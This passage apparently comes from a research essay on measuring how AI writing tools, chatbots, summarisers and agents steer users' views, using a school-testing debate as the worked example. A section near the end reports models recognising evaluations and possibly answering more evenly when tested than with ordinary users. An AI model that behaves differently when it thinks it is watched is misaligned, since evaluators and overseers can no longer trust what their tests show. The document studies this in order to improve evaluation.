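accepted lean = (accepted suggestions for − accepted suggestions against) ÷ all suggestions shown

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 suggestions about standardised tests, of which 300 support the tests, 200 oppose them and the rest take no side. Writers accept 30% of the supportive suggestions and 20% of the opposing ones, so the accepted lean is (90 − 40) ÷ 1,000, or 0.05. Part of this comes from the writers, who seem to prefer arguments for testing. If the tool had made 250 suggestions for each side, the same acceptance rates would give an accepted lean of (75 − 50) ÷ 1,000, or 0.025, so the model's own lean explains half of the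 original 0.05.

Some of the unfinished sentences should support the tests, some should oppose them and some should take no side, because models tend to continue the argument a writer has begun. Researchers should also report which way all the suggestions lean, because even those that writers reject can shift their views.

For rewriting, the basic measure is the shift in stance that Tsirtsis and colleagues used. The shifts can average zero even when the model makes both sides sound more extreme, so researchers should also report the average size of the shifts regardless of direction, or a measure such as the stance preservation rate. They can estimate how much of the shift is classifier error by scoring texts in which a person has corrected only the spelling.

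### Measures for summaries, chat and agents

A summary can favour one side by keeping more of its points:

coverage gap = share of supporters' points kept − share of opponents' points kept

In the example of the 200 public comments, the 104 supporters make one point between them and the 96 opponents make three. A summary that omits only the 12 comments about disabled pupils keeps the supporters' point and two of the opponents' three, a gap of 33 percentage points. If researchers count parents instead, the summary covers all the supporters and 84 of the 96 opponents, a gap of 12.5 percentage points. Researchers can avoid choosing between the measures by reporting both, since counting parents gives little weight to a serious problem that affects few people, and counting points gives one parent's unusual complaint as much weight as a concern shared by dozens.

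To measure order, researchers can shuffle the comments, generate a new summary each time and record which side comes first. If the order depends on which comments the model reads first, the model favours the beginning of its input. If supporters always come first, the model may lean towards them or may be putting the majority first. To find out which, researchers can swap the numbers, so that 104 parents oppose the tests and 96 support them. A model that follows the majority will then put the opponents first.

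A chat test should include neutral questions as well as paired questions from opposite sides of an issue, and it should continue for several turns, since a lean may appear only when the user pushes back. A model that argues persuasively for whichever side the user names would do very well on the paired questions, but it can still change users' views. Researchers therefore also have to compare the views of people who used the model with those of people who used a neutral version, and recruit people from both sides of the issue.

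Evaluating an agent means measuring how far its choices depart from the user's own. Suppose 100 people read neutral descriptions of five reading tests and rank them. Each then gives an ordinary request to an agent that hasn't seen the ranking, and the agent orders the favourite test for 60 of them. It may simply have misunderstood what the other 40 wanted. If the five tests are equally popular and the agent's errors are random, each test should get about eight of those 40 orders. If 28 go to one publisher's test, the agent probably leans towards it.

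To measure reversals, researchers should let people change the order without penalty and show half of them the rejected tests beside the agent's choice. If 5% change their order without seeing the alternatives and 25% do so after seeing them, about a fifth of users would keep a choice that they would have changed had they seen the alternatives. This part needs people who have not ranked the tests beforehand, because ranking makes them more familiar with the options than ordinary users are.

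### One issue in every interface

To compare the interfaces, a research team could write three system prompts for one model, making it favour standardised tests, oppose them or treat both sides equally. A fourth version would keep the product's usual prompt. All four versions would have access to the same list of facts and arguments, but each interface would use as much of the list as it normally does. An agent asked to buy a test would assume that the district wants one, so it needs a different task. It could choose which five reports to buy for the board from a set of ten, five for the tests and five against.

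| Interface | Task | Measured in the output | Measured in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inline completion | Email a colleague about the tests | Lean of suggestions shown | Acceptance, final text, views |
| Rewriting | Improve a finished letter | Shift in stance | Changes the writer undoes, views |
| Chat | Ask whether the tests help pupils | Even-handedness, answers to neutral questions | Views |
| Summary | Condense 200 comments | Coverage gap, order | Views, estimate of what parents want |
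| Agentic action | Buy five of ten reports | Number of reports on each side | Departures from own ranking, reversals, views |

The output measures have different units, so a coverage gap of 12.5 points can't be ranked against an accepted lean of 0.025. A rough common scale uses the version that favours the tests as the upper limit:

share of possible lean = (usual version − balanced version) ÷ (favouring version − balanced version)

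Suppose the accepted lean is 0.025 with the balanced version, 0.05 with the usual one and 0.125 with the favouring one. The usual version shows a quarter of the possible lean. If the agent buys an average of 2.5, 3.1 and 4.5 favourable reports in the same versions, its usual version shows 30% of the possible lean. These shares measure how strong the lean is in each interface, but not how much it influences people.

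The team can measure the effect on people in the same unit in every interface. It would randomly assign each participant to one interface and one version, then ask everyone the same question about testing, hidden among unrelated ones. Asking again a month later would show whether the effect lasts. Participants could also divide a small bonus between a group that campaigns for testing and one that campaigns against it, so that their choice has a real consequence. Because people see many more completions than summaries, the team should report the effect of a typical week's use as well as that of one task.

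### How many people a trial needs

In a trial with two equal groups, the number of people needed depends on the square of the standardised effect, d:

n per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

The formula gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size d. A result must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the usual 5% level, and adding 0.84 raises the chance of detection to 80%. The factor of 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both groups' averages.

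Detecting an effect of 0.36 SD, like that of the open conversation in the eight-week experiment, requires about 120 people per group. Detecting the covert chatbot's effect of 0.034 SD, which is roughly a tenth as large, requires about 13,600. A trial big enough to detect the effect of a persuasive chat could therefore easily miss the effect of a quieter interface, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the quieter interface is harmless.

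Asking people for their views beforehand reduces the sample size a study needs. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of r, researchers can multiply the sample size by 1 − r². A correlation of 0.8 would reduce the sample from 13,600 people to about 4,900. It is best to ask some weeks earlier, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues did, so that people don't feel committed to their first answer.

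Trials of agents can be much smaller when the effect is large. A trial needs about 40 people per group to detect that an agent raises one publisher's share of orders from 30% to 60%, but about 3,800 per group to detect an increase from 30% to 33%.

A company that wants to show that its product has little steering effect needs a different sample-size calculation, because a non-significant result from a small trial is weak evidence that the effect is small. Under the usual assumptions, showing that an effect lies within 0.05 SD of zero takes about 6,900 people per group if the true effect is zero.

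Tests run on models without human participants need enough different prompts. If researchers collect 100 suggestions for each of 20 unfinished sentences, the 2,000 suggestions are not independent, because those for the same sentence tend to be similar. With m suggestions per sentence and a correlation of ρ between them, the effective sample size is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If ρ is 0.2, the 2,000 suggestions give about as much information as 96 independent ones. Adding sentences would help far more than generating more suggestions for each.

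### When a test of the model is enough

A test without human participants can be enough when the model's output is itself the outcome. For example, a board can check whether a summary represents parents fairly by comparing it with their comments. An agent's purchases are also an outcome if users seldom reverse them, and so is an edited letter that the writer sends without reading. With inline completion, the outcome also depends on which suggestions people accept.

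Changes in people's views are harder to predict from a model's outputs. Counting manipulative tactics does not reliably predict these changes. Counting factual claims works better in political chats, but nobody has shown that it works for completion or summaries.

Output tests are more reliable for ruling out a difference between two versions of a product. If both versions produce the same range of outputs for the same inputs, they can't steer people differently. A company could run one trial with people, then repeat the cheaper output tests for every new model and run another trial only when the outputs change noticeably. The first trial matters because comparing outputs can't show that the original version was harmless.

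### The finished product

Outside researchers usually test a model without a product's system prompt because they can't see it. Kran and colleagues list this as a limitation of DarkBench. The system prompt can make a large difference. In long test conversations about self-harm in Anthropic's September system card, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time through the API without a system prompt and 94% of the time in the app. The exact rates are uncertain because there were so few conversations, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

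A product may not use the model that testers think they are testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that when Anthropic's apps flagged a prompt for Claude Fable 5, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. Through the API, the same prompts led to a refusal unless the tester had turned on a similar fallback. In the coding attacks reported in Anthropic's September card, the older model handled 95% of the requests to Fable 5.1 that received a valid response. Testers should therefore record which model answered, the date and the user's settings, and repeat the test after updates.

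Developers can test their own products with the real system prompt, memory and search, and could give outside researchers access to do the same. Without that access, researchers can collect outputs from ordinary accounts, or ask volunteers to install a browser extension like the one Agarwal and Sen used.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states linked awareness of being tested to one of the model's choices in 43% of audit conversations. cheema objects that Anthropic did little to estimate how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. OpenAI also acknowledges in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that such awareness limits its alignment tests. A model that recognises a paired political question as a test might answer more evenly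 than it would for an ordinary user. Prompts taken from real conversations, such as those in IssueBench, should make a test harder to recognise, and a sample of real use with users' consent would be better still.

### Repeated use and noticing

A single session can't show whether influence accumulates. Researchers could randomly assign people to one, five or twenty writing sessions with an assistant that favors one side of an issue. People would use a neutral assistant for any remaining sessions, so that everyone writes equally often. If the effect levels off after five sessions, further use maintains it without increasing it. The product's logs should record how often the issue came up and how many suggestions people saw, so that researchers can tell weak influence from rare exposure.

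Researchers should ask about people's views before asking whether they noticed any steering, because questions about steering can make people suspicious. The steering questions can start with an open one about how the tool behaved, then ask whether it favoured a side and, if so, which one. Researchers should ask users of the neutral version the same questions. If 22% of users of the leaning version correctly say that it favoured the tests, but 8% of users of the neutral version say the same, the lean accounts for only about 14 percentage points of the detection rate.

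People who use summaries or agents may have seen no visible sign of steering, so it is better to ask whether they can name a point that the summary omitted or an option that the agent rejected. Asking everyone every week during a long trial would also prompt participants to look for bias, so researchers should ask different participants at each stage.

### The missing neutral baseline

Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition or measure of political bias. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate its idea of objectivity did not score zero on its own bias test. A sceptic could reasonably ask how anyone can measure a departure from neutrality without knowing what neutrality is.

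Some comparisons don't need a neutral point. If average support for testing is 54 with a version that favours the tests and 47 with a version that opposes them, the difference is 7 points wherever neutrality lies. Comparing that difference across interfaces shows which interface gives a lean the most influence. Researchers can also detect a lean without deciding which product is best, by swapping details. If an agent buys a product more often when they exchange only the publishers' names, it favours one of the names.

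To measure how much an ordinary product steers people, researchers need a baseline, and their choice of baseline can affect the result. Röttger and colleagues compared models' texts on 20 issues with the views of American voters, on a scale from −1 (complete opposition) to 1 (complete support). On the death penalty, Democrats were almost evenly split at −0.04, while the models scored between −0.51 and −0.47. Across all 20 issues, the models were on average about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. These distances don't establish that a model should match the average voter. The voters were volunteers on a website and may differ from the wider public.

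Users' impressions are another possible baseline. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, describes research in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in models' answers on contentious topics. Asking the models to be more neutral made users trust them more. But people can judge only the bias they notice, so this baseline would be of little use for summaries and agents.

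Because no baseline is perfect, researchers can choose two or three before the trial and report the result for each. For the school board, these might be writing without AI, a version of the product whose answers both sides approve of, and a version that gives each side equal space. If the usual product raises support for testing compared with all three, the lack of a perfect baseline hardly matters. If it raises support compared with one baseline but lowers it compared with another, researchers should report both results instead of a single figure.

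### Simulated users and the cost of trials

Testing with models that play users is much cheaper than recruiting people. But Anthropic called its influence-campaign result inconclusive because the model scored too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between levels of ability, and because Claude simulated the targets. The company points out that simulated targets can't show whether a person would come to trust the model or keep a changed belief.

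Simulated users are more useful when the test doesn't depend on human psychology. Researchers can give a simulated shopper a fixed ranking of products, then calculate exactly how far an agent's choice departs from it. They can also use simulated users to hold thousands of long conversations and find the topics on which a chatbot is most biased. Before using simulated users to estimate how often people accept a suggestion, notice a bias or return a product, researchers would have to run the same trial with people and check that the simulated users react similarly in each interface.

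Short trials with people are less expensive than one might expect from their sample sizes. At the $1.50 that Jakesch and colleagues paid each participant, paying two groups of 13,600 people would cost about $41,000. A trial with eight weeks of use would cost far more. Researchers can save money by testing outputs first and running trials only for the issues and interfaces that show a lean.

Companies could also run experiments with their existing users, who are numerous enough for very small effects to be detectable. Deliberately giving some of them a more biased product without their consent would be hard to justify. A company that has found a bias in its product could instead give the correction to a random half of consenting users first, and compare the two groups' views before giving it to everyone.
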